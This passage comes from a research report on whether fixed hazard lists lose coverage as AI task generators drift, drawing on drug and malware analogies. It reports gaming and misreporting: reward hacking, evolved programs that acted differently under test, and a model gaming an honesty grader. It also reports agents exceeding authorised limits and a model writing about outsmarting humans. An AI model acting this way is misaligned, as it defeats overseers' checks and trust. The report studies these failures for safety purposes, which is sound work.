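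The count depends partly on generated code that checks whether the robot has solved a task, and this code can be wrong. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements matched the code's results 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would disagree with the code about roughly 6 of the 22 tasks the robots trained on. Later tasks may therefore build on tasks that were wrongly marked as solved.

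The other judgement is the language model's view of what is interesting, which the full system also uses to choose its tasks. The version without a model of interestingness is therefore scored on a criterion it never used, which may explain some of its low ANNECS-OMNI score.

All of these runs used PyBullet, a simulator of objects that move, collide and fall. The generator can write code for a box and call it a gas stove, but PyBullet can't simulate the stove catching fire. This limits the kinds of hazard the runs could produce, and running more than 200 iterations would not remove the limit. The runs therefore don't test how well a fixed list would work if the generator could move from collisions to fires, chemicals or computer networks.

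### When POET runs out of new courses

Wang and colleagues ran the original POET and Enhanced POET five times each. Each run lasted 60,000 iterations and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The system tried to create new courses every 150 iterations, which gives 400 rounds of task generation per run, far more than in the OMNI-EPIC runs. A course counted as solved once a walker reached the end with a score of at least 230.

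The two versions' ANNECS counts rose at a similar rate at first, but the original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, a third of the way through. Enhanced POET's count kept rising in almost a straight line, slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this slight slowdown to harder courses, because walkers take longer to master them and the generator may use only mastered courses as parents.

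The Enhanced POET paper attributes the original POET's plateau to its courses, which contain only a few types of obstacle with regular shapes. The main comparison can't prove this, because Enhanced POET changed both the search and the courses, but two side experiments support it. On the old courses, as described earlier, the new novelty measure produced no more variety than the hand-coded one. A stricter rule for moving walkers between courses also left variety and difficulty unchanged, though it saved about a fifth of the computation. So most of the later novelty probably came from using a neural network to generate the terrain.

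The original POET produced few new types of challenge after its first 20,000 iterations, so a fixed list of the hazards seen by then would have missed few in the remaining 40,000.

That conclusion is not quite secure, because ANNECS ignores tasks that demand no new skill. It checks each course against every walker from the run, including retired ones, and doesn't count a course that any of them can already cross easily. Blocking the door of an occupied room wouldn't count either, because it is hazardous but takes no new skill. New hazards can therefore appear while the ANNECS curve stays flat, and the curve may rise even when all the new tasks are harmless.

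Wang and colleagues also compared early and late courses. From each of five Enhanced POET runs, they took one course from the first tenth, one from the middle and one from the last tenth, each time choosing the course on which the walker's initial score was lowest. They trained new walkers on these 15 courses with two standard algorithms, using as much computation as POET had. The algorithms could solve early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones. A hand-made curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to its full height in steps of 2% gave similar results. Because the researchers picked the hardest courses at each stage, the test doesn't measure how much a typical course changed, but it does show that late courses could require skills that a new walker doesn't easily learn.

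One of these skills was bracing for a landing after a fall from a great height. The fourth entry on the sample hazard list covers rewards for jumps or falls of more than a metre, so the list would catch a task that taught this skill to a real robot. Each run began on flat ground, which has no such hazard, so drift can also bring listed hazards into a run that started without any.

Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET's count to flatten eventually too, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only a limited range of ground. They think this limit comes from the world of obstacle courses, and that the algorithm itself is arguably unbounded.

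### Mazes and courses that became harder

Over five runs, Dennis and colleagues measured the number of blocks in PAIRED's mazes, the distance from start to goal, and the length of the shortest route between them. The mazes began with few blocks and short routes, and gained blocks and longer routes as the learners improved. Mazes with random layouts showed no such trend. Only PAIRED kept lengthening the routes that learners could complete. Under minimax training, completed routes stayed about as short as those of learners trained on random layouts. Mediratta and colleagues saw PAIRED's mazes become sparser instead, so even the increase in blocks depends on how well the adversary trains.

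No one had specified a maze to PAIRED's generator, whose parameters were a start, a goal and some blocks. Yet its learners solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a more difficult maze in 18%, while learners trained on random layouts solved neither. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* later reported that PAIRED succeeded 45% of the time on the labyrinth but only 2% on the maze, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the learners acquired some ability to navigate mazes, which someone reading the generator's parameters might not have predicted.

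ACCEL's mazes ended up with more blocks and longer solutions than those of any method Parker-Holder and colleagues compared it with, including PAIRED. Part of the increase was inevitable, because ACCEL started with empty rooms, which can only gain blocks. But the empty start can't explain why ACCEL overtook the experiment's random generator, which placed anything from 0 to 60 blocks.

They also followed the descendants of single mazes. In one family, four versions of the learner, saved at points from a quarter of the way through training to the end, could all solve the generation 27 maze. By generation 63, only the two latest versions did well. Across 20 families, the earliest version could reliably solve only mazes with short routes and few blocks, while the final version solved nearly all the mazes. These experiments compare early tasks with late ones directly, which a cumulative count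 like ANNECS does not do.

The clearest figures come from the two-legged walker. ACCEL's first courses had stumps no higher than 0.4, gaps no wider than 0.8 and ground roughness no greater than 0.6. As in the POET experiments, a course counted as extremely challenging if it had stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5, each at least six times the starting limit. Over ten runs of 50,000 updates, courses that met all three thresholds took up a growing share of the level buffer.

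As with POET's courses, a single entry for wide gaps on a fixed list would still cover this kind of change. The generator combined obstacles in harder ways, but they were still stumps, gaps and rough ground, each with a fixed maximum. A maze's fixed grid also limits its block count and route length.

### Lava

In another ACCEL experiment from the same paper, the hazard is one of the parameters. The learner crosses a seven-by-seven grid where some tiles are lava. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, each step costs 0.01, and touching lava ends the attempt with no points. ACCEL starts with empty rooms and edits them by adding or removing lava. The comparison methods place between 0 and 20 lava tiles.

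Over five runs, ACCEL soon produced levels with more lava than any other method, and the learner still scored close to perfect on them. The arrangement of the lava also changed. In one family of levels, lava gradually surrounded the starting point until only one way out remained. In another, it narrowed the corridor to the goal and finally blocked it, so the learner had to take another route.

A list with the single entry "lava" would cover every level containing lava, however much lava the generator added. A narrower entry, such as "a corridor with lava on both sides", would match levels in the middle of the second family but miss those at the end, where the corridor no longer exists.

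More lava also doesn't mean more hazardous training. The reward teaches the learner to keep away from lava, so these levels are closer to safety practice than to lessons in causing harm. A count of dangerous objects could rise throughout a run in which every task made the learner more careful. (The lessons were only partly successful. After training, the learner averaged 1.0 out of 1 in empty rooms but 0.49 on test levels with ten lava tiles and 0.35 with twenty.)

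### Families of near-copies

Parker-Holder and colleagues also measured what proportion of the highest-regret levels in ACCEL's buffer came from just ten parents in the lava world. It was considerably larger with a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random ones than with a buffer of 10,000 that took in random levels 10% of the time. The learner with the more concentrated buffer also did worse on test levels with ten lava tiles.

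Difficulty can rise despite this kind of concentration. A buffer may hold increasingly hard levels that all descend from ten rooms. Average block counts would rise, but a list that covered those ten families would still cover the harder levels.

Language models that write their own practice problems also tend to repeat themselves. A hazard list might stay accurate while this happens because the generator produces so few new tasks. Once developers add diversity rewards and repetition penalties, the generator could again produce hazards the list doesn't cover, so a list that did well with the first version of a system may do worse with the improved one.

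### How to measure coverage directly

OMNI-EPIC is a suitable system for measuring a hazard list's coverage over a run, because its task space is wide and Faldor and colleagues have released the code. One possible design is as follows:

1. Two teams write hazard lists before the run, and nobody changes the lists afterwards. One team sees only the three starting tasks, and the other works from general knowledge of robot accidents.
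2. The researchers run the full system and the version without an archive several times each. They use real training if they can afford it.
3. At set points, such as the start and after 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, they freeze the system and draw a large batch of proposals with no safety filter.
4. They shuffle the proposals from all stages and both versions. Reviewers who have not seen either list read the code, watch the robot where a trained one exists, and mark each proposal as harmless or hazardous, with a rating for severity.
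5. Other reviewers decide which of the hazardous proposals each list covers. People do this step so that an automatic checker's mistakes don't look like gaps in the list.
6. The researchers calculate current coverage twice, once for all proposals and once for those that pass the novelty check. They also report the number of unlisted hazards per 1,000 proposals.

If the claim is right, coverage will fall further in the version with the archive. If it falls equally in both versions, rewarding novelty is not the cause. If it stays level in both, the claim is wrong for this generator and these lists. If only the team that saw the starting tasks loses coverage, much of the problem comes from how people write lists.

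Such an experiment would need a lot of labelling. If one proposal in ten is hazardous, a little below the 12% in the labelled AutoRT sample (which included some tasks that were infeasible rather than hazardous), a batch of 500 proposals contains about 50 hazards. If coverage fell from 80% to 60% between two such batches, a standard test would detect the fall only about 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the researchers would need about 290 hazards, and so 2,900 proposals, in each batch. Five batches from one version would come to 14,500 proposals, or 725 hours of labelling at three minutes each. The experiment would actually need more than this, because tasks from the same run tend to resemble one another and the design needs several runs.

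A pilot would take much less work. Faldor and colleagues have published the task descriptions and code from their 200-iteration run online, so someone could write a hazard list from the three seeds, without looking at the other tasks, and have others label the tasks. At five minutes per task, labeling would take about 17 hours. The pilot would share the weaknesses of simulated learning and could detect only a very large effect. If each half of the run contained ten hazards and the list matched nine in the first half, it would have to match three or fewer in the second for Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

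## Reported cases of unforeseen tasks and behaviour

Without measurements of this kind, the third premise, that hazards exist outside the list, rests mainly on reported cases. A case can show that capable people failed to foresee an outcome, but not that unforeseen outcomes become more common over a run, so it is weaker evidence for shrinking coverage than a comparison of early and late tasks. Most published cases involve unforeseen behaviour on a task that a person wrote, whereas OMNI-EPIC's moving platforms were new features of the tasks themselves.

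### Four surprises from digital evolution

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. They sent a call for stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories. A hazard list would have covered some of these surprises well and others poorly.

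In an experiment on automatic program repair, candidate programs scored well if their output was close to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores although their code was plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave every candidate full marks when it had nothing to compare. A reasonable fixed list would have included file deletion, because any programmer knows that untested code can delete files, and its writer would not have needed to guess that deletion would raise the score.

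In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They produced a force so large that the simulator's stored value rolled over to zero, which counted as no stress. Any list of hazards for this problem would have included excessive force, but a checker that relied on the simulator's reading would have passed these programs. The list would have failed because the checker did not match the programs to the listed hazard, just as AutoRT's filter missed unsuitable proposals.

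The third case is closest to the systems in this report because its algorithm, MAP-Elites, rewarded variety. MAP-Elites keeps the best solution it has found for each of many kinds of behaviour. Researchers used it to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Some of the resulting controllers hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart. The arm then held the box firmly and carried it to a wide range of positions. A general list of robot hazards might include picking things up, but someone writing a list for this robot would have had good reason to leave it out because the gripper was locked.

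Charles Ofria's experiment used digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. To prevent mutations from making them copy faster, he had the system measure each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminate it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, which never changed. Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but some organisms then performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. A list of harmful actions would hardly have included failing to copy,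 because stopping is normally the safe thing for a program to do.

Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. This makes it hard to judge, knowing how each case ended, what a reasonable list would have contained. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will produce, but still get comical results in new experiments. An experienced researcher's list would therefore probably have covered more of the 32 cases than a beginner's.

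None of the four cases shows drift. Feldt's braking programs appeared so early that a list without an entry for them would have been incomplete from the start. The deleted files and the organisms that stopped copying came later, but the tasks had not changed in the meantime. The cases do support the view that it is difficult to write down everything a score fails to penalize. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot that reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase on the way. A designer could try to penalize every such accident, but Lehman calls this "often unrealistic, and at best tedious", because people use a great deal of background knowledge to judge what is fragile or important.

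He also says that so few of the stories involve harm because simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics usually contain only walls and the objects the task needs, such as a light switch, which leaves the robot nothing to damage. The collection is good evidence that outcomes surprise designers, but much weaker evidence of how many of the surprises would be hazardous outside a simulator.

### A model that sets its own coding tasks

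In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them. Each task used a Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples. Training could start from a single program that returned its input unchanged.

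The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the published setting of eight attempts, a task's reward is 0.875 if the solver gets it right once, 0.5 if it does so four times, and zero if it always or never does. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks the solver can still occasionally do, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. The learnability score in Sampling For Learnability, by contrast, is highest for a task the learner solves half the time.

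This formula has no term for novelty. The proposer is encouraged to write new tasks only by its prompt, which includes six earlier tasks picked at random and an instruction to produce something different. Every valid proposal is then stored, even if it earned no reward, so near-repeats can get in. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the changing examples with a fixed prompt, the average mathematics score fell by about 5 points and the coding score by about 1. They suggest that the examples help by making the tasks more diverse.

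The system also screens its tasks against a fixed list of 15 Python modules and functions that no proposed program may use. The proposer's instructions include the list. Its stated purpose is to protect the computer that runs the programs, and some entries, such as those for random numbers and the current time, also help ensure that a program gives the same answer every time. A puzzle about guessing a four-digit door code would pass because it needs none of the forbidden modules.

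Even for its own purpose, the list as printed has gaps. Zhao and colleagues mention shutil, a module that can delete whole folders, as an example of what the filter blocks, but the printed list omits it. It also omits os.remove, Python's ordinary command for deleting a file. If the printed list is complete, a program like the one that deleted the answer files could have got past it. (They recommend running the code through an outside service for greater safety.)

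In this study, a version of the model based on Llama-3.1-8B unexpectedly wrote in its reasoning that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". A list of forbidden modules could not have caught the statement, because the filter checks the programs and not the reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues describe such reasoning as occasional and mention "several instances", but they do not give a rate. A run with the published settings produces 192,000 responses (500 steps of 384 each), not counting the extra attempts used to estimate difficulty. The worrying responses they mention could be nearly all that occurred or a small fraction, depending on how many responses anyone read. Because of these instances, they called for oversight and research on safety-aware training, and they listed as a limitation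 that they had not addressed how to manage such a self-improving system safely.

It is also unclear whether the self-generated tasks caused the worrying reasoning. All the instances the paper mentions came from the Llama model, while its main experiments used Qwen models, so the choice of starting model may have mattered more than the tasks. Showing that the task generator was responsible would require training the same Llama model on a fixed set of problems and finding that such reasoning appeared less often.

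In the study, training on coding puzzles alone raised one model's average mathematics score by 15.2 points. A model could pick up an unsafe skill in the same way, from tasks that match no entry on a hazard list.

### Training environments written at scale

Absolute Zero is a research project, but companies now also generate training tasks in large numbers. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic environment as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario that a model can interact with. One might be a simulated shop with a customer database, or a copy of a software project with a bug to fix.

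*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's language model, describes a pipeline that systematically generates training data for tool use. According to *Agent World Model* (2026), this pipeline creates thousands of executable environments. *Agent World Model*'s own pipeline has produced 1,000 varied environments, each written as code and backed by a database. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully automatic pipeline that supplies data for every stage of training a research agent, without human annotation.

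The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources of tasks for a coding model. The first is changes that programmers have submitted to real projects on GitHub, which the pipeline turns into tasks that a computer can run and check. The second is a process that inserts bugs into existing code and writes a description of each bug. The pipeline leaves out the test files that trigger each bug so that the model can't use them as a shortcut, and it validates tasks by running them.

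Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that practice at finding bugs might also make a model better at finding flaws to exploit. Running the code can show that a bug is real and that a repair works, but not whether the practice has this effect.

The Qwen pipeline and *Agent World Model* both aim explicitly for variety, but a generator can produce varied tasks without rewarding novelty. If developers create 1,000 environments and train only on those, the tasks can't drift during the run. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on each, finish in about 167 hours, and then write the hazard list. The argument that a fixed list's coverage shrinks applies more strongly when the generator keeps producing environments during training and chooses them by comparing them with earlier ones or by testing the current learner, as Absolute Zero does.

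Human operators refused AutoRT's unsuitable tasks, an incidental safeguard that automation removes. When one program writes a task and another runs it, nobody can refuse the task unless the developers add a review step.

### Sorting environments by risk

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company already had an automated system that reviewed every reinforcement-learning environment before and during training, but people had to judge the environments it flagged. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flawed ones were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

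In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks, configuration errors and reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the assigned task. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were fixed. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and that other flawed environments had gone undetected.

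That summer, after AI agents at several organisations exceeded their authorised limits during testing, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that monitors the model's behaviour in those environments. Most reinforcement learning has since resumed. Some high-risk environments remain paused until a person reviews them, and others until the classifier is updated.

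This kind of sorting requires less foresight from reviewers than a hazard list does. In principle, they can hold back an environment because, for example, it gives a model powerful tools, without naming the harm that might follow. The classifier also monitors what the model does, so it may catch a problem that the task description did not reveal. However, reviewers can still misjudge an environment that looks routine and put it in the wrong group.

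OpenAI requires its strictest security safeguards for all work that uses its Astra models, which it believes may have a critical level of cyber capability, and for all other cyber-related work. When it described this policy, a significant number of workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

A reviewer cannot tell from the model or the subject whether a task can be won by cheating, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that this matters. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also behaved worse in simulated cybersecurity tests than it had before this training.

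The 80 environments were hazardous because of faults in their scoring. A list that bars tasks about weapons or hacking would miss an ordinary task with faulty scoring. An entry that barred every task open to cheating would cover all 80, but someone would still have to find the loophole in each one. The digital-evolution researchers had the same difficulty with their scores.

A smaller case from February resembles theirs even more closely. Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Neither habit is dangerous in itself, but a sensible hazard list would be unlikely to include either.

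In a follow-up post, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

Anthropic attributes the flawed environments to the pace of production and to messy code that had built up over time. The environments also had human owners, whom the company asked to test and fix what they had built. These events are therefore not evidence that novelty-seeking generators cause hazards. They are relevant to hazard lists only because Anthropic, even with automated checks and human reviewers, could not vet its environments as quickly as it made them, and a generator that never stops would add to that burden.

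### Which cases reach print

The other cases in this section were published because somebody found them remarkable, but Anthropic's figure of more than 10% comes from a search through all the environments in its production mix. It counts harmless faults along with dangerous ones, so it is not a rate of hazards.

Lehman and colleagues call their collection a "greatest hits". They asked for surprising stories and then chose from those they received, so the 32 cases can't be used to estimate how often an evolutionary run goes as expected. The 90 submissions would mean that 18% of experiments produced a surprise worth reporting if they came from 500 experiments, but only 0.18% if they came from 50,000. They leave the question of frequency to future work and suggest surveying researchers, though a survey would still depend on what people remember and choose to report.

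Surprises can also go unreported because researchers usually fix the bug an algorithm has exploited, rerun the experiment and publish only the successful version. Lehman and colleagues say that reviewers often punish papers that depart from this convention, and that most of the stories had previously spread by word of mouth. The published cases may therefore greatly understate the number of surprises while exaggerating the share of runs that contain one.

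Reported cases leave out nearly all of the hazards that lists successfully catch. If a generator proposes cutting paper with scissors and a filter rejects the task under an entry on sharp objects, nobody has anything surprising to send to a mailing list. Even a complete record of the misses would not be enough to calculate a list's coverage, because that also requires a count of the routine matches.

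## What happened to fixed lists in drug control, malware detection and AI content safety

Drug agencies and malware researchers count both the hazards a list caught and those it missed, so their figures come closer to measuring coverage than collections of surprising cases do. In both fields, new dangers kept appearing for years after people had settled on a fixed description of what was dangerous. Published lists of AI hazards have a much shorter record.

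### Drugs named one at a time

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 works much like the hazard list for the R2D2 robot. It applies to the drugs and chemical families it names, so a chemist who slightly alters a banned molecule may be able to sell the result legally until the government adds it. Shops sold these products as "legal highs", and officials call them new psychoactive substances. By 2018, the Act covered more than 500 of them (Home Office, 2018).

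The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects reports of these substances from around the world. It had counted 1,396 by October 2025 (UNODC, 2025) and more than 1,500 by August 2026 (UNODC, 2026). *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026), a UN news story reprinted by Global Issues, reports that seizures now contain five times as many different drugs as before 2000.

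However, many of the substances on the market in any one year are not new. UNODC (2026) counted 755 in 2024, including 118 reported for the first time. A list of every substance reported by the end of 2023 would therefore have covered 637 of the 755, or 84%. A real list would have covered fewer, because governments take time to add entries.

A fixed list misses more substances as the years pass. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reproduces European figures that count each substance once, in the year it was first reported, much as a novelty archive would. They show 519 first reports from 2011 to 2017. A list of every substance first reported from 2011 to the end of 2014 would have contained 304 of them, or 59%.

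First reports of new substances have fluctuated, though. In Europe, they climbed from 48 in 2011 to 101 in 2014, then fell to 51 in 2017. The European drugs monitoring centre suggested that national controls and law enforcement in China, where these drugs are often made, may explain the fall. Worldwide, first reports reached their lowest level in a decade in 2022 before increasing again, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). The totals also depend on who has reported so far. UNODC's count for 2024 was 688 in October 2025 and later rose to 755.

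A list can cover more if its entries name chemical families. In July 2025, China introduced class-wide controls on nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids. Laboratories then detected more orphines, opioids with a different structure, according to UNODC. One of these, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl. The timing suggests that suppliers moved to a family the controls didn't cover, but it doesn't prove that the controls caused the change.

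The drug figures are good evidence for the third premise, that hazards exist outside the list. The fourth premise, that the list doesn't change, is false for drug control because governments have kept adding substances. Their additions give a rough idea of what an unchanged list would have missed.

### A ban that describes an effect

The Psychoactive Substances Act, which came into force in Britain on 26 May 2016, was meant to stop sellers from evading drug bans by altering the molecule. It bans the production, supply and import, for human consumption, of any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. An altered molecule is therefore still banned if it keeps the effect that customers are paying for.

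Coffee and wine fit the same description, so the Act needs a list of exceptions. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines, and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. In its review two and a half years later, the Home Office found no evidence that the ban had harmed trade in the exempt products, and the government had not needed to amend the exceptions.

The Act largely ended open sales. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold these substances, and another 31 shops had shut down. The share of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%, or from about 244,000 people to 143,000. The Home Office thought the Act had probably caused much of this fall, but there was no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country.

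New substances continued to appear. The government's forensic early warning system identified eight in the year to March 2016 and eight in the following year, which was mostly after the ban. These numbers are small, and the system tested samples from different places each year. A Welsh testing project found 128 substances on the market in the year before the ban and 73 in the year after. Part of that drop may be due to the 1971 Act, which began to cover a large group of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016.

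The Home Office suggested that chemists still had reasons to invent new drugs, because they sell to other countries and because the 2016 Act carries lighter penalties than the 1971 Act. A rule can therefore cover almost all new hazards without stopping people from producing them. By this report's measure, coverage would be close to 100%, but someone would still have to find the drugs and enforce the rule.

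The ban's breadth has had several drawbacks. It applies regardless of a substance's potential for harm, as *Have legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?* in The Pharmaceutical Journal notes. Because it does not single out the most dangerous drugs, the government has continued to move those into the 1971 Act, including 29 in June 2017.

The broad definition also makes cases harder to prove. A forensic laboratory has to match the suspect substance to a reference sample, and prosecutors need evidence that it is psychoactive. If nobody has tested the compound before, the police must commission tests before deciding whether to prosecute. The courts rejected defendants' arguments that nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine, that it was not psychoactive, and that the tests on synthetic cannabinoids were inadequate. In Scotland, prosecutions did not begin until May 2017, when evidence that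 met Scottish corroboration rules became available.

The two laws can also interfere with each other. In December 2016, the government's drug advisers recommended temporary control of etizolam, a sedative, and several other drugs under the 1971 Act. Drugs controlled under that Act are exempt from the newer law, and a temporary order does not ban possession, even in prison. The minister refused because the change would have made possession in prison legal. The drugs came under permanent control six months later.

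After the Act, street dealers took over much of the trade in these substances, and use in prisons did not fall. Between the year before the Act and the year after, deaths involving the substances fell from 42 to 30 in England and Wales but rose from 125 to 304 in Scotland, mainly because of etizolam. Most of the Scottish deaths also involved other drugs, such as heroin, and the review does not show that the Act caused either change.

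### Malware classifiers tested on later apps

Unlike drug control, malware detection has experiments in which researchers hold the description of hazards fixed and measure what it misses. One traditional method checks programs against a list of known signatures. Many newer detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and can recognise programs that resemble malware in their training data. This makes them more flexible than a list, but a classifier that is not retrained can also become outdated.

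For *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps dating from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained three published types of classifier on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from the next two years. Researchers had often mixed apps from all dates before dividing them into training and test sets, so a classifier could learn from malware newer than the apps it was tested on.

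A classifier's F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that it flags), and a perfect score is 1. When the training and test sets mixed apps from different dates, the classifiers DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained only on apps older than the test apps, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Recall, the share of malware that a classifier detects, is the closest equivalent to a hazard list's coverage. Averaged over the two test years, it was 0.48 for DREBIN, 0.20 for MaMaDroid and 0.53 for a third classifier, which used deep learning.

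In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on about a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014. The one with the highest initial score missed less than 2% of other malware from those years, but 51% of malware from 2016 and 2017 and 64% from 2018 to 2025. It wrongly flagged less than 3% of harmless apps in every period, so it mainly failed by missing new malware. The collection included 1,380 families of related malware, of which only ten appeared in every year up to 2024.

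The decline was uneven, with F1 scores recovering somewhat between 2019 and 2022 and then dropping again in 2024. Part of the 2024 drop may come from the test data. Haque and colleagues found relatively little malware for 2017 and for 2023 onwards, and Pendlebury and colleagues show that F1 falls when malware makes up a smaller share of the test apps, even if the classifier catches the same proportion of it. Malware's share of the test apps does not affect the miss rates in this way, but they varied a great deal from year to year.

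Other data show a smaller or shorter decline. On an older collection of apps from 2012 to 2018, the same type of classifier missed 22% of malware at first and 48% a year later, but the miss rate then levelled off, averaging 45% over the last four years. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the earlier study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) also found that this kind of change was less pronounced in Windows malware and malicious PDF files.

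These experiments are the best evidence outside task generation for the second and third premises together. The mix of hazards changed, and many of the newer ones fell outside a description that had worked well at the start. The fourth premise holds here because the researchers chose not to update the classifiers.

### What retraining recovers

Pendlebury and colleagues then tested what happens when the description does change. Each month, they retrained DREBIN and MaMaDroid with correct labels for some of the latest apps. In the versions with limited labelling, they chose the apps the classifier was least certain about. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two test years.

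| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the improvement of labelling all of them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 1% sample would take about nine days of work spread over two years, while labelling everything would take 900 days, which is longer than the two years.

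Choosing the cases a classifier is uncertain about is likely to miss new kinds of malware that it confidently labels harmless, so the classifier's worst mistakes may be the last to be corrected.

Over a longer period, updating slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) started with apps from 2013 and tested a method that adds up to 400 new labels a month and retrains the classifier each time. Using features from the apps' code and the permissions they request, it scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Another update method's score fell to 0.21 in the last period, so how developers update a classifier also matters.

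### Lists of AI hazards

Lists for AI content safety name kinds of text or requests that a model or filter should treat as harmful. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. AIR 2024, a list compiled from government and company policies, has 314. A single broad category can contain dozens of narrow ones, so the number of categories doesn't show how many hazards a list covers.

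MIT's AI Risk Repository shows how such a list can grow. The first version, from 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 documents, and by 2025 it held more than 1,600 from 65 documents. Every entry comes from an existing document, so the increase reflects both how much the compilers had read and how many risks people had thought of. The repository also sorts its risks into broader groups, which increased only from 23 to 24, with the addition of risks from interactions between AI systems. A hazard list with one entry per group would have needed a single addition while the number of recorded risks doubled.

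The lists differ, so a developer who adopts one will leave out hazards that appear on another. This gives some support to the third premise. It gives no evidence about whether the population of hazards changes, because nobody compiled these lists by following one system's output over time.

A classifier can sometimes apply categories it was not trained on. Meta trained its Llama Guard filter, released in 2023, on six categories of harmful content. The filter reads the category descriptions as part of its prompt, so a developer can replace them without retraining. On examples that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories, Llama Guard did about as well as OpenAI's moderation tool. But both sets of categories include violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, so this mainly tested whether the filter could handle familiar hazards under different definitions. To test it on an unseen hazard,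 researchers would have to remove every example of, say, fraud from the training data and then count the fraudulent requests it missed.

### How far the comparison extends to task generators

Drug makers and malware authors gain by avoiding the list. A chemist who invents an unlisted drug can sell it with less risk of prison, and a malware author profits only if detectors miss the malware. Most of the task generators in this report, including POET and ACCEL, get no reward for avoiding a list. We should therefore expect a list to lose coverage more slowly with these generators than in drug control, for the same amount of change.

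The comparison is closer when the list affects what the generator proposes, as when a generator learns from a filter's rejections. Some generators, such as those in SkillHarness and Absolute Zero, receive the rules directly. But a generator that sees the rules may have no incentive to get around them, and may simply follow them.

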